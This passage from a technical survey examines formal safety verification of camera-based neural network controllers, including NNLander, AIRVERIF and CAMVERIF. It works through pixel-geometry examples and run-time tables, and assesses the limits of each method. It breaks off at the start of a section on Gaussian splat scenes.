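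Computing μ exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, and the usual upper bounds are too loose. Santa Cruz and Shoukry instead assume a value of μ, build the graph of possible moves between cubes, and check the safety property on the graph. They increase μ until the property fails. The largest μ for which the property holds is the permitted variation, and an ordinary network verifier only has to confirm that the controller stays within it in each cube.

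They tested this on a simulated aircraft flying at 25 m/s. Its controller, which they trained by imitation, has two layers of 128 neurons and sets the pitch rate every 0.1 seconds. The largest permitted variation was 1.1 in the model's units, or 63° per second. Building and checking the graph took between 33 minutes and almost two hours for each value of μ. The network verifier, PeregriNN, then took an average of 76 seconds per cube, and the paper reports that the controller satisfied the property.

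The property only requires the aircraft to avoid one unsafe region, around an altitude of 200 metres with the pitch at 1 radian. The graph search looks 20 steps ahead, which is two seconds of flight, or 50 metres. The paper gives run times for 100 random cubes and for cubes 1 to 500. At the reported average, checking all 4,096 would take about three and a half days. The example shows that off-the-shelf tools can verify a camera and a controller together, but it is far from a proof that the aircraft lands safely.

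### Moving parts drawn on a fixed background

In NNLander, the image changes only because the aircraft moves, and Estornell and colleagues point out that NNLander allows only a rotation combined with a translation. Their method handles colour images and scenes in which several objects move separately. It represents the picture as a stack of cut-outs, one for each object. Each cut-out has an image Y and a mask α, which is 1 where the object covers a pixel, 0 where it doesn't, and in between at the edges. A known function of the state determines how to rotate and shift each cut-out.

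Acrobot, a standard control problem with two linked arms, needs two cut-outs. The first arm rotates by its joint angle θ₁. The second rotates by its own angle θ₂ and then shifts by (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the length of the first arm in pixels, so that it stays attached to the end of the first. With Y₀ as the background, each pixel of the final image is

Y = Y₀(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + Y₁α₁(1 − α₂) + Y₂α₂

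after the rotations and shifts. Suppose a pixel lies entirely on the first arm, which is grey with a value of 0.5, and the second arm is black and covers between 0% and 40% of it. The formula reduces to 0.5(1 − α₂), so the pixel lies between 0.3 and 0.5.

Passing the rotation directly through CROWN can take too much memory and give useless bounds. Estornell and colleagues therefore begin with DeepG, an earlier tool for images under geometric transformations. DeepG samples the range of angles and shifts, fits a linear upper and lower bound to each pixel, and then corrects the bounds until they provably hold over the whole range. A modified version of CROWN propagates these bounds through the blending formula and the controller. The equations of motion turn the resulting range of commands into a box of next states, and the procedure repeats from that box.

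The paper claims soundness but states no theorem for the whole procedure. The guarantee rests on two earlier results that it quotes, one for DeepG and one for the family of methods that includes CROWN. If each step encloses every possible output of the step before, the final box contains every reachable state. This argument assumes that the equations of motion are known, that the computed range of angles and shifts includes every value the states can produce, and that the blending formula gives exactly the image the controller receives. If a simulator draws the edge of a tilted arm slightly differently from a rotated cut-out, for example, the proof covers only the cut-out version.

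### Reachable sets for CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot

Estornell and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train six-layer controllers for CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot. The largest images were 100 × 100 colour pixels, which gives 30,000 inputs, compared with 256 in the landing example. They compared the computed boxes with states sampled from the same starting range, and described the boxes as useful for several time steps. The experiments had no unsafe region, so the results show how tight the boxes are but do not prove any system safe.

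The paper measures tightness as the distance from each side of the box to the nearest sampled state. This slack grows at every step, most visibly for the angle of Acrobot's second arm. It is also larger for 100 × 100 images than for smaller ones. Image size itself may be the cause, but each size has its own controller, and the one trained on large images may behave more erratically. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

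The published run times, in seconds, cover only the step that bounds the image:

| Image size | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

A hundredfold increase in pixels makes this step 36 times slower for Pendulum, but only 7 times slower for CartPole and 11 times slower for Acrobot. Later steps take longer than early ones because they start from larger boxes, which cover wider ranges of states.

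All three benchmarks show a flat scene from the side, with a camera that does not move toward or away from anything. Shifting, rotating and scaling a cut-out would not reproduce the view from an approaching aircraft. The near end of the runway doubles in width in the image as the aircraft moves from 400 to 200 metres away, but the far end, 3,000 metres further on, grows by only 6%, so no single scale factor fits both. Estornell and colleagues consider their method suited to simulation, where the state is available and the scene separates into objects, and say that real scenes would need further guarantees.

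### Texture, occlusion and clutter

A real approach image contains grass, tyre marks, shadows and haze, whereas NNLander's contains only two lines. Colouring the surfaces would not be enough, because the colour that reaches the camera depends on the light. Akinwande and colleagues use a generative model instead of a formula because of lighting and weather. A cut-out can have a photographed texture, but it shows the object from only one side and in one light. NNLander also leaves out sensor noise, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry list among its limitations.

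Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, judge that detailed models of landing cameras and racing-car LiDARs have limited expressiveness and do not generalise to real systems. This criticism is fair for ordinary colour cameras but less convincing for event cameras, which record brightness changes at each pixel and so produce something close to a moving line drawing.

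*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026), a successor to NNLander, models flat objects made of polygons, such as a stop sign built from eight pieces, and lets the camera move in all six dimensions of its pose. As in the earlier work, the weights of the camera network come from geometry, not training. This network is used to train a second one that estimates the camera's pose from an image with a certified limit on the error. The limit applies to open-loop estimation, and the estimates agreed with it in tests with an event camera facing a traffic sign.

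The certificate holds only if the whole object is in view, the real image differs from the computed one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise, and poses that produce the same image are close together. A plain square sign looks the same after a quarter turn, so no estimator could distinguish the two orientations, and the method has to exclude one of them. For ordinary cameras, Santa Cruz and colleagues suggest that a segmentation network could pick out the object first. The proof would then start from the network's output, and the network's errors would have to stay within the noise limit.

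Projective geometry alone can handle occlusion in principle, but doing so complicates the analysis or limits the scenes it covers. The LiDAR method handles occlusion exactly by adding further cuts to the floor plan for each obstacle corner that can hide something. NNLander doesn't need to handle it, since both runway edges lie on flat ground. Estornell and colleagues fix the front-to-back order of the cut-outs in advance. This works for Acrobot, where the same arm is always drawn on top, but not for a car driving around a parked van, because the van can appear in front of a sign at first and behind it later.

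Clutter is harder because nobody knows its shape in advance. Santa Cruz and colleagues model a cluttered picture as the target's image combined with the image of everything else, where a pixel is 1 if it is 1 in either image. Their system detects the target, filters out pixels that could not belong to it, and then estimates the pose. Unknown objects can add bright pixels to the combined image but never remove them, so the model cannot represent a branch that covers part of the stop sign.

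## Regions of space from which a camera sees the same image

A scene built from triangles can include trees, buildings and road markings, and comparing depths at each pixel determines which object is visible there. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, use such scenes to verify a drone that follows a road past obstacles. Sun and colleagues had divided their robot's floor into polygons within which the LiDAR reading is an affine function of position. A camera image has a finite number of pixels and colours, so a small enough movement may not change it at all. If the image is the same throughout a region, the network's command is too, and running the network once finds that command.

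### The scene, the drone and the property

The researchers drew the scenes in Blender, a 3D design program, and cite track tests as evidence that results from simulated scenes carry over to real ones. Each corner of a triangle, or vertex, has a position and a colour. The pinhole camera always faces along the negative z axis, so its pose reduces to a position (xp, yp, zp). The depth of a vertex at (x0, y0, z0) is zp − z0.

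The drone model simplifies a real Parrot Bebop 2 quadcopter that had flown along several roads. Its network has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. It takes a colour image of 49 × 49 pixels and outputs a command to go left, straight or right. In the model, each command sets a constant velocity until the next image, either straight ahead or at 30° to one side. The camera never turns, so the drone slides diagonally when it goes left or right.

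The goal is to prove that every trajectory from a given initial region reaches a target region without hitting a triangle on the way, which is a reach-avoid problem. The target is everything beyond a plane across the road. Habeeb and colleagues assume that the drone moves forward by at least a fixed amount at every step, so it cannot hover or circle forever. They treat the drone as a single point, but say that the method extends easily to a body with flat faces.

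### Why a small movement leaves the image unchanged

To draw a triangle, the renderer projects its three vertices into the image and moves each one to the top-left corner of the pixel it falls in. It then colours every pixel whose centre lies inside the resulting triangle. The triangle's shape in the image therefore depends only on which pixels its projected vertices fall in. Moving the camera without turning it changes the depth of every vertex by the same amount, so where triangles overlap, the same one stays in front.

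Habeeb and colleagues use the term "pixel torch" for the pyramid of space that a single pixel covers. The torches move with the camera, and the image does not change as long as each vertex in the scene stays inside the same torch.

The column that a vertex falls in is

a = floor( l(x0 − xp) / (pw(zp − z0)) )

where l is the focal length, pw is the width of a pixel on the image plane, and floor rounds down to a whole number. If the camera moves to (x, y, z), the vertex stays in column a as long as

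a ≤ l(x0 − x) / (pw(z − z0)) < a + 1.

The camera's position appears in both the numerator and the denominator, which looks awkward for a solver. But the depth z − z0 is positive for anything in front of the camera, so multiplying by it preserves the inequalities:

a·pw(z − z0) ≤ l(x0 − x) < (a + 1)·pw(z − z0)

Only x and z are unknown here, so both conditions are linear in the camera's position. The vertex's row gives two similar conditions on y and z. Together, the four conditions enclose a pyramid of camera positions with its tip at the vertex. NNLander had to change coordinates to remove the same division because it needed a formula for the image, not just the borders where the image changes.

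One of the paper's example cameras has a focal length of 0.035 m and an image plane 0.02507 m wide with 1,920 pixels across, so each pixel is about 13 micrometres wide. At a depth of 10 m, the strip of camera positions that keeps a vertex in one column has a width of

pw(z − z0)/l = 0.00001306 × 10/0.035 ≈ 0.0037 m.

A sideways movement of about 3.7 mm moves the vertex by one pixel. A smaller movement can be enough if the vertex starts near a pixel border. For a vertex 0.4 m to the right of the camera, the formula gives 107.2 before rounding, so the vertex is in column 107. The camera can move about 0.7 mm to the right or 3.0 mm to the left before the column changes. It can move 7.4 cm forward, because a vertex near the middle of the view moves outward slowly as the camera approaches.

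An image-invariant region has to satisfy these conditions for all vertices at once. The paper illustrates this with a triangle whose vertices are all 14.5 m in front of the camera, where the strips are 5.4 mm wide. By the formula, the conditions for the left vertex hold if the camera moves up to 1.7 mm to the left or 3.7 mm to the right. For the two vertices on the right, the limits are 4.5 mm to the left and 0.9 mm to the right. The image therefore stays the same only where these ranges overlap, from 1.7 mm left to 0.9 mm right, which is about half the width of a single strip.

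Triangles that extend beyond the edge of the view need extra conditions, because the renderer cuts them off at the edge and the new vertices this creates must also stay in their pixels. The conditions remain linear because the camera never turns, so the new vertices slide along the triangle's sides in proportion to the camera's movement. But a sliding vertex can change depth, and possibly colour, without leaving its pixel. The published proof covers only which pixels the vertices fall in, so it needs a further argument where a cut triangle overlaps another or has vertices of different colours.

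The result also depends heavily on this renderer, which snaps vertices to pixel corners. Snapping can displace a triangle's outline by up to a pixel, or about 15 cm at a distance of 10 m for the drone's coarse camera. If the renderer blended colours along edges, almost every camera movement would change the image, and the regions would shrink. With random sensor noise, even a motionless camera would produce different images.

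### Following regions to the target

AIRVERIF, the tool that Habeeb and colleagues built, first divides the initial region into invariant regions. It uses Z3, a constraint solver, to find any position in the initial region, and computes the invariant region around it. It then finds a position outside that region and repeats the process until no positions are left uncovered.

For each region, the basic algorithm, CheckSafety, does the following:

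1. It renders the image from one position in the region and runs the network on it to get a command.
2. It shifts the whole region by the distance the drone travels under that command.
3. It computes the convex hull of the old and new regions, which contains every path between them, and reports a collision if the hull touches a triangle.
4. It discards any part of the new region that has reached the target, divides the rest into invariant regions, and repeats the procedure on each.

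None of these steps adds an impossible state, because all positions in a region produce the same command and shifting a region by a fixed distance is exact. If the algorithm reports a collision, there is a starting position from which the drone crashes. If it finishes without finding one, every trajectory is safe. Unlike most methods in this field, CheckSafety can therefore prove a system unsafe as well as safe.

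The network can be a black box because the algorithm only runs it on ordinary images, one at a time. The layers can be of any type, and a larger network only makes each run slower. Sun and colleagues' search through ReLU patterns, by contrast, is practical only for tiny networks. Running the network also accounts for rounding, which proofs usually ignore by assuming real-number arithmetic, provided that the drone's computer produces the same outputs. All this requires the images within a region to be identical. If noise could change even one pixel by one unit, a single run would no longer determine the command, and the verifier would have to analyse the network itself.

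Exactness also requires simple motion. For more realistic dynamics, Habeeb and colleagues suggest enclosing the next positions in a sound over-approximation, which would allow false alarms. They say the method could handle a turning drone if each turn is independent of position, because all positions in a region would then share one heading. An unknown initial heading would be harder to handle, since the pixel formula would contain the sine and cosine of an unknown angle.

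### Grouping regions that lead to the same command

Many images lead to the same command, so treating each region separately repeats work. A second algorithm, AbstractCheckSafety, groups all regions with the same network output, takes their convex hull and moves the hull as one piece. With three possible commands, each region leads to at most three groups to follow, however many images it contains.

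The hull of a group can include positions outside the group. Suppose the initial region consists of three strips side by side, and the network outputs "straight" in the outer two and "right" in the middle one. The hull of the outer strips covers the middle strip, so the analysis also moves the middle strip straight ahead. If a tree stands in front of the middle strip, the algorithm reports a collision that cannot happen.

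AbstractCheckSafety therefore checks every collision before reporting it. It first moves the original regions in the group one by one to see whether any of them hits the triangle. In the example, neither outer strip does, so the collision is spurious and the search continues. If a region does hit the triangle, the algorithm takes the part that leads to the collision, shifts it back by the previous command, and intersects the result with the regions of the previous group. It repeats this until it reaches the initial region or nothing is left, and reports the collision only if some starting position remains. This makes the final answer exact, although the sets that the algorithm moves forward are over-approximations.

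### Searching for unsafe trajectories

Engineers need many different collisions to retrain a faulty network, so the third algorithm, FindCollisions, keeps searching after it finds a collision and explores the most dangerous regions first. It gives each point in the scene a potential, which is the sum of 1/distance over the nearby obstacles and rises fastest toward them. A region's priority is the cosine of the angle between the direction of fastest rise and the direction the drone is commanded to fly. A drone flying directly at a tree has a priority of 1, and one flying 30° to the side of it has a priority of about 0.87.

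Habeeb and colleagues compared FindCollisions with simulations that use the same priorities but follow single random points rather than regions. Each method had 30 minutes per scene. In seven of the nine scenes, the simulations found no collisions, while FindCollisions found between 1 and 12 in each, taking between 27 seconds and 12 minutes to find the first. Collisions were rare in these scenes, and a random point is unlikely to land in a narrow band of unsafe starting positions, whereas a region covers the whole band.

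The simulations did better than FindCollisions in the two scenes where collisions were common. They found the first collision within a second and found 23 and 15 in total, compared with 8 and 3 for FindCollisions. The totals are not quite comparable, because a simulated collision is one trajectory and each collision from FindCollisions represents a region of trajectories.

### Seventeen road scenes

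The verification experiments used 17 scenes of a road with tree-like obstacles. The smallest has 16 triangles with 36 edges, and the largest has 286 triangles with 786 edges. The drone usually starts somewhere in a cube with sides of 1 cm and has to fly 9.5 metres. CheckSafety had a limit of 30 minutes and AbstractCheckSafety had none. This table gives a selection of the runs:

| Edges in scene | CheckSafety | AbstractCheckSafety | Outcome |
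|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 54 s | 2 min 58 s | safe |
| 39 | 3 min 42 s | 3 min 15 s | safe |
| 66 | timed out | 4 min | safe |
| 78 | 5 min 34 s | 1 min 3 s | collision |
| 313 | timed out | 40 min 9 s | safe |
| 336 | timed out | 17 min 18 s | safe |
| 636 | timed out | 27 min 38 s | safe |
| 786, smaller initial region | timed out | 16 min | safe |
| 786, different starting place | 1 min 9 s | over 45 min | collision |

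The 18 runs include the largest scene twice. CheckSafety proved two runs safe, found collisions in seven and timed out on nine. AbstractCheckSafety proved that the nine runs that had timed out were safe, and agreed with CheckSafety on the others. CheckSafety sometimes found a collision much faster because it follows the first image it generates all the way to the target, while AbstractCheckSafety first generates every image in the region.

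In the largest scene, Z3 could not list all the images from the usual cube within the three-minute limit per request. An incomplete list is enough to report a collision, because every region on it is real, but it is not enough to prove safety. The researchers therefore proved safety for a block a quarter of the cube's size.

Even a successful proof covers a tiny range of starting positions. Covering a start region of one cubic metre would take a million cubes with 1 cm sides. The steps are also long. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) uses the same drone model, and its search tree for the simplest scene has 12 nodes over 10.5 metres, which implies steps of nearly a metre. The real drone takes an image about every 33 milliseconds, so it would have to fly at about 27 m/s to move that far between images. At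 5 m/s, the 10.5 metres would take more than 60 steps.

### Why the number of regions gets out of hand

Every vertex adds borders where its pixel row or column changes, and each border that crosses the initial region can cut it into more pieces. For the drone's 49 × 49 camera, a vertex 10 metres away changes column every 14.6 cm the camera moves sideways and row every 10.9 cm it moves vertically. A 1 cm cube therefore has about a 7% chance of containing a column border for that vertex and about a 9% chance of containing a row border.

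With 100 such vertices, about 7 column borders and 9 row borders cross the cube. Treating them as a regular grid gives about 80 regions. The same rough calculation gives 6,400 regions for 1,000 vertices and 630,000 for 10,000, so multiplying the vertices by ten multiplies the regions by up to a hundred. Higher camera resolution also increases the number of regions, to about 55,000 for 100 vertices at 1,920 × 1,080 pixels.

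Some of these borders are unnecessary. The conditions apply to every vertex in the field of view, including those hidden behind other objects, so AIRVERIF can split a region in which the image does not change. Mitra and colleagues give the number of possible images as an upper limit on the number of regions. This limit is finite, but for a 49 × 49 colour image it has more than 17,000 digits.

The number of regions also grows as the drone moves, because CheckSafety moves each region and divides it again at every step. Habeeb and colleagues describe this growth as exponential in the number of steps. AbstractCheckSafety limits how many sets it has to move by grouping regions, but it still has to find every invariant region in each set first.

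Finding each region is also slow. A region has at least four inequalities for every visible vertex, and a position lies outside the region if it violates any one of them. Each request to Z3 has to exclude all the regions found so far, so Z3 must choose an inequality to violate for each of those regions. In a detailed scene, each region has thousands to choose from. When Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues ran AIRVERIF on a scene of buildings with 5,187 edges, it took more than nine hours to find 22 regions, about 25 minutes each, and the list was still incomplete.

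AIRVERIF did not finish on any tested scene with more than 636 edges. The size of the initial region also matters. In a scene with only 39 edges, AIRVERIF finished in about two minutes for a 1 cm cube but hung on a 3 cm cube, which has 27 times the volume. The 2024 paper therefore replaces the full decomposition with interval images, which are inexact at first, and restores exactness only where a possible collision requires it.

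## Interval images of mesh scenes

AIRVERIF stalls in detailed scenes because it has to list every image the camera can take from a region. CAMVERIF, a 2024 tool by Habeeb and colleagues, avoids this by computing one interval image for each region the drone might occupy. It then uses a network verifier to find the commands possible for that interval image. The mesh scenes and the drone model are the same as before.

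### What makes an interval image sound

Each picture from the drone's camera consists of 7,203 channel values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Let γ(I) be the set of all pictures whose values lie within the bounds of an interval image I, and let X be the set of images that the camera can take from a region. The interval image is sound for that region if

X ⊆ γ(I)

The tightest sound interval image bounds each channel by its smallest and largest values over X. Even this interval image loses the correlations between pixels. For example, if X consists of two images that differ by one unit in ten channels, γ(I) contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 images.

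Finding the tightest interval image directly would require generating all of X, as AIRVERIF does. Habeeb and colleagues therefore rejected this approach and considered treating each triangle as if it were alone in the scene. A single triangle's picture depends on only three vertices, so few pixel borders cross the region. By the rough calculation used earlier for whole scenes, three vertices 10 metres away cut a 1 cm cube into about 1.5 regions on average. A program can render every possible picture of each triangle and then, for each pixel, take the union of the colour ranges over all triangles.

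The result is sound but very loose, because it ignores which triangle is in front. If a red wall hides a green hedge at some pixel, that pixel's range includes both red and green. It usually includes the background colour too, since a picture of a single triangle shows background everywhere outside that triangle.

### Depth intervals for each triangle

The version that Habeeb and colleagues adopted gives each pixel a range of depths as well as colours. For a single triangle, the procedure is:

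1. Divide the region into parts from which the triangle's picture stays the same.
2. In each part, find the smallest and largest depth of each vertex. The camera never turns, so a vertex at z0 has depth zp − z0, and only the camera's forward position zp matters.
3. For each pixel the triangle covers, take a weighted average of the three lower bounds to get a lower bound on the pixel's depth. Do the same with the upper bounds. The weights depend on where the pixel's centre lies among the three projected vertices, and they are never negative, so the true depth lies between the two results.
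4. Give every other pixel the background colour and an infinite depth.
5. Merge the pictures from all parts by taking the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound for each channel and for the depth.

This produces an interval depth-image of the triangle. If a red triangle covers a pixel from some camera positions but not from others, the pixel's depth might range from 10 metres to infinity, and its colour from red to the white of the background.

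When a triangle extends beyond the edge of the view, the renderer cuts it, which creates new vertices. The procedure also bounds the depths of these vertices, a step that AIRVERIF's proof had left out. A smaller gap remains in the treatment of colour. As published, the algorithm gives a covered pixel the colour of the triangle's first vertex, whereas the renderer blends the colours of all three, so the two agree only if each triangle has a single colour. This is easy to fix for a triangle wholly in view, because the blended colour is also constant within each part of the region.

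### The depth-based union

The next step combines the triangles at each pixel. Let u be the smallest of their upper depth bounds there. At least one triangle is no farther away than u, so any triangle whose lower depth bound is greater than u must be hidden. The pixel's colour range covers the colours of all the remaining triangles.

Take a pixel that a red and a green triangle both cover, and let the camera's forward position vary by 0.5 metres. From the nearest position, the red triangle's vertices have depths of 9, 10 and 12 metres. If the pixel's weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the red triangle's depth there is

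0.5 · 9 + 0.25 · 10 + 0.25 · 12 = 10 m

From the farthest position, every vertex is 0.5 metres deeper, so the red depth interval is [10, 10.5]. Let the green triangle be parallel to the image plane, with a depth interval of [10.3, 10.8]. Its lower bound of 10.3 is less than the smallest upper bound, 10.5, so the union keeps both colours. The red and green channels each range from 0 to 255, while blue stays at 0. These ranges also allow yellow and black, which neither triangle has.

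In fact, the pixel is always red. When the camera moves back, both triangles recede by the same amount, so the green one is always 0.3 metres behind. The separate depth intervals lose this link, but cutting the range of positions in half is enough to settle the order:

| Camera's forward position | Red depth | Green depth | Colours allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 0.5 m range | [10, 10.5] | [10.3, 10.8] | red and green |
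| Nearer half | [10, 10.25] | [10.3, 10.55] | red |
| Farther half | [10.25, 10.5] | [10.55, 10.8] | red |

The experiments mostly use a 1 cm cube, which makes the depth intervals much narrower than this. Partial coverage is therefore probably a more common cause of loose bounds. Suppose a wall consists of two triangles, and the edge between them passes over a pixel's centre as the camera moves. Each triangle covers the pixel from only some of the positions, so both have an infinite upper depth bound. By the rules above, the pixel may then take the background colour or the colour of a tree behind the wall, although the camera sees only the wall. This can happen at every seam, and detailed meshes have many.

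Loose depth bounds are still sound. Suppose triangle A is visible at a given pixel from some camera position. The union could leave out A's colour only if another triangle, B, had an upper depth bound below A's lower bound. Then B would be nearer than A from that position, so B would be visible at the pixel instead of A.

The theorem applies to the tool's own renderer, which interpolates depth linearly across the image. In true perspective, 1/depth varies linearly, which would put the red triangle in the example at 9.86 metres instead of 10. Where two surfaces are close together, a difference of this size could change which one is in front.

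### From possible commands to a tree of regions

CAMVERIF runs α,β-CROWN once for each command to determine whether any picture in the interval image would make the network score that command highest. The possible directions are the commands for which such a picture exists. AIRVERIF could treat the network as a black box, but this step requires access to the network's weights, and α,β-CROWN has to support all of its layers.

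The algorithm builds what Habeeb and colleagues call an abstraction tree, with the initial region as its root. For each region that is not yet wholly inside the target, it computes the interval image, finds the possible directions, and adds one child region per direction by shifting the whole region one step. It checks each step for collisions as AIRVERIF does. The scene is safe if every branch ends in the target and no collision turns out to be real.

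If the network commands "left" throughout the left half of a region and "straight" throughout the right half, the algorithm moves the whole region both ways. Half of each child region then consists of positions that the drone cannot reach by that route. Shifting a region doesn't change its size, so over-approximation adds branches to the tree, up to three per region, whereas in most closed-loop methods it enlarges the reachable set.

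### Deciding whether a collision is real

A branch that hits a triangle may contain only unreachable positions at the point of impact, so the algorithm traces the collision back toward the start. It projects the triangle along the flight direction to find the part of the region whose path crosses the triangle. It then shifts this part backward along the branch to the most recent region that had more than one possible direction. It can skip the regions in between because all positions within each one lead to the same command.

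For example, suppose the initial region is a cube 1 cm wide whose interval image allows both "left" and "straight", and the straight branch hits a tree. Tracing the collision back shows that only a drone starting between 0.6 and 0.8 cm from the cube's left side would hit the tree by flying straight. The algorithm computes a new interval image for this slice alone. The collision is spurious if the new image allows only "left", because no drone in the slice then flies straight, and real if it allows only "straight".

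If the slice still allows both directions, the algorithm splits it. For example, the piece from 0.6 to 0.7 cm might allow only "left", which rules that piece out, and the piece from 0.7 to 0.8 cm might allow only "straight", which confirms the collision. In three dimensions, the algorithm encloses the traced-back part in a box and cuts the box into n × n × n pieces. It cuts the undecided pieces again, up to a set number of rounds. If the branch has earlier regions with several possible directions, the confirmed pieces must pass the same test at each of those regions.

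If any pieces are still undecided after the last round, the algorithm uses AIRVERIF's image-invariant regions to check them. This fallback lets Habeeb and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that it returns "safe" exactly when all trajectories from the initial region are safe. In a complex scene this guarantee is mostly theoretical, because finding the invariant regions can take too long even for a small piece.

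When the algorithm shows that a collision is spurious, it dismisses the collision but continues to extend the same branch of the tree, including its unreachable positions. One loose interval image can therefore cause several spurious collisions later.

### Experiments on roads, warehouses and a model of London

The experiments cover two controllers: the road-following drone's network from the earlier work, and a network that steers a warehouse robot along a yellow line on the floor. Habeeb and colleagues trained the second network, which has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on hand-labelled images of a synthetic warehouse. The robot's camera and motion are similar to the drone's.

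The road scenes have between 36 and 786 edges. Four more detailed outdoor scenes, including the buildings scene that had defeated AIRVERIF, have between 5,187 and 11,091. Five warehouses have between 8,334 and 50,376. The largest scenes are two models of London built from OpenStreetMap data, with 68,400 and 95,850 edges. Most runs start from a 1 cm cube. All ran on a desktop computer with an Intel i7 processor, and the AIRVERIF times are for its faster algorithm, which groups regions by command. This table gives a selection:

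| Scene | Edges | Distance to target | AIRVERIF | CAMVERIF | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 36 | 10.5 m | 2 min 58 s | 3 min 24 s | safe |
| Road | 39 | 10.5 m | 2 min 6 s | 3 h 9 min | safe |
| Same road, 3 cm cube | 39 | 10.5 m | hung | 1 h 3 min | collision |
| Road | 171 | 10.5 m | 2 min 50 s | 1 min 49 s | collision |
| Road | 336 | 10.5 m | 17 min 18 s | 12 min 1 s | safe |
| Road | 636 | 10.5 m | 27 min 38 s | 4 h 45 min | safe |
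| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | hung | 48 min 22 s | safe |
| Pine trees | 11,091 | 6.5 m | hung | 1 h 4 min | safe |
| Pine trees | 11,091 | 25.5 m | hung | stopped after 20 h | undecided |
| Warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | hung | 35 h 37 min | safe |
| London | 95,850 | 10.5 m | hung | 76 h 25 min | safe |

CAMVERIF reached a verdict in 28 of the 33 runs, proving 21 safe and finding a real collision in the other 7. AIRVERIF hung on 13 of those 28. Mitra and colleagues call this a substantial gain in scale over invariant regions.

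CAMVERIF's gain is limited to scenes that AIRVERIF could not handle. Of the 15 runs that both tools finished, AIRVERIF was faster in 12, and in eight of those CAMVERIF took more than 20% longer. These counts come from the paper's results table, although its text describes the tools as more evenly matched. The largest gap in running time was in the 39-edge scene, where CAMVERIF found three spurious collisions and had to examine 240 pieces to rule them out.

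The advantage in large scenes comes from the time per region growing much more slowly than the number of edges. The average time per region in the tree is 17 seconds for the 36-edge road and about 12 minutes for the smaller London model, which is 43 times as long for 1,900 times as many edges. Twelve minutes is still a long time for one step of about a metre, and a drone that used every camera image would need far more steps.

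### How much the large proofs depend on the network

An interval image helps a proof only if it rules out some commands. On the 36-edge road, it ruled out two of the three commands at every step, so every drone in the starting cube follows the same sequence of commands. Habeeb and colleagues report that interval images ruled out an average of about 36% of the possible directions across all scenes, and between 12% and 21% in the warehouses.

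According to the results table, the interval images for the smaller London model left all three commands possible in each of the 403 regions, and no branch touched a building. The drone would therefore have reached the target safely whatever commands the network chose. In the larger model, interval images ruled out five of 1,191 directions. These two runs show that CAMVERIF can process scenes with nearly 100,000 edges, but they provide almost no evidence about the controller. Leaks at the seams of the mesh may be one reason the interval images were so loose.

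(A tree that tripled at each of a dozen steps would have far more than 403 regions. Presumably the tool merges regions that several routes lead to, or the drone takes longer steps in these scenes. The paper does not explain.)

There is also little evidence about collisions in detailed scenes. According to the paper's introduction, the tool can detect unsafe trajectories in scenes with tens of thousands of edges, but all seven collisions it found were in road scenes with at most 313 edges. Only two of the 28 runs that finished produced any spurious collisions, so refinement was rarely needed in those runs.

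Refinement mattered more in the five undecided runs, all of which had a target 25.5 metres away. In four of them, CAMVERIF dismissed a total of ten spurious collisions before the 20 hours ran out. The analysis loses precision quickly over a longer flight, as in the pine scene. With the target at 6.5 metres, the analysis tree had nine regions, each with a single possible command. At 25.5 metres, it had reached 117 regions when the run stopped, and the interval images had ruled out only four of 351 directions. Habeeb and colleagues expect that CAMVERIF would prove all the scenes safe if it had enough time. Their theorem guarantees only that it would reach the correct verdict, which could be a collision in these five cases.

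Each proof also applies to only one version of the network, so engineers who retrain the controller have to repeat the network queries. They could reuse the interval images for any region that the new controller might still visit, because an interval image depends on the scene and the region, not on the network. *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Habeeb's doctoral thesis, includes the work on interval images and also presents a different approach to retraining. It bounds how far the outputs of two versions of a network can differ, and how far the resulting motion can then diverge, so that a proof for the old version might carry over to the new one. The thesis tests this on a rocket landing system.

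### Restrictions on motion and scene

The camera can move but not turn. Turning it would change the depths of different vertices by different amounts, and the borders between invariant regions would no longer be flat, so CAMVERIF's linear constraints for each triangle would fail. The depth-based union would still work, because it needs only a range of colours and depths for each triangle, which a program can obtain by any method. Habeeb and colleagues list changes in orientation as future work, along with moving objects and additional sensors.

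The constant-velocity motion model is just as simple. A real quadcopter has momentum, so two drones at the same place with different speeds would end up in different places after the same command. The positions in a region would then no longer all move by the same amount, and tracing a collision back to earlier positions would take more than shifting the region.

The commands must also come from a finite set. A network that outputs a steering angle would give a range of angles for each interval image, and the next region would have to cover the results of all those angles. The regions would grow with each step, and the exact check for real collisions would no longer apply in its present form.

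The scenes are synthetic, and nothing in them moves. In track tests that Habeeb and colleagues cite to support simulation, 62.5% of behaviours that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the real track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The other safe simulated behaviours, about one in 15, were unsafe on the track, and a proof about the simulated scene cannot rule out such failures.

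## Bounding every image of a Gaussian splat scene

CAMVERIF works on triangle meshes, and its camera cannot turn. In March 2025, Li, Ji and colleagues presented AbstractSplat, which lets the camera both move and turn. It works on Gaussian splat scenes, which software can reconstruct from photographs. Like CAMVERIF, it produces an interval image. Splats have soft edges, so there are no useful image-invariant regions to list, and AbstractSplat instead carries linear bounds through each step of the rendering formula.

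### What a splat scene contains

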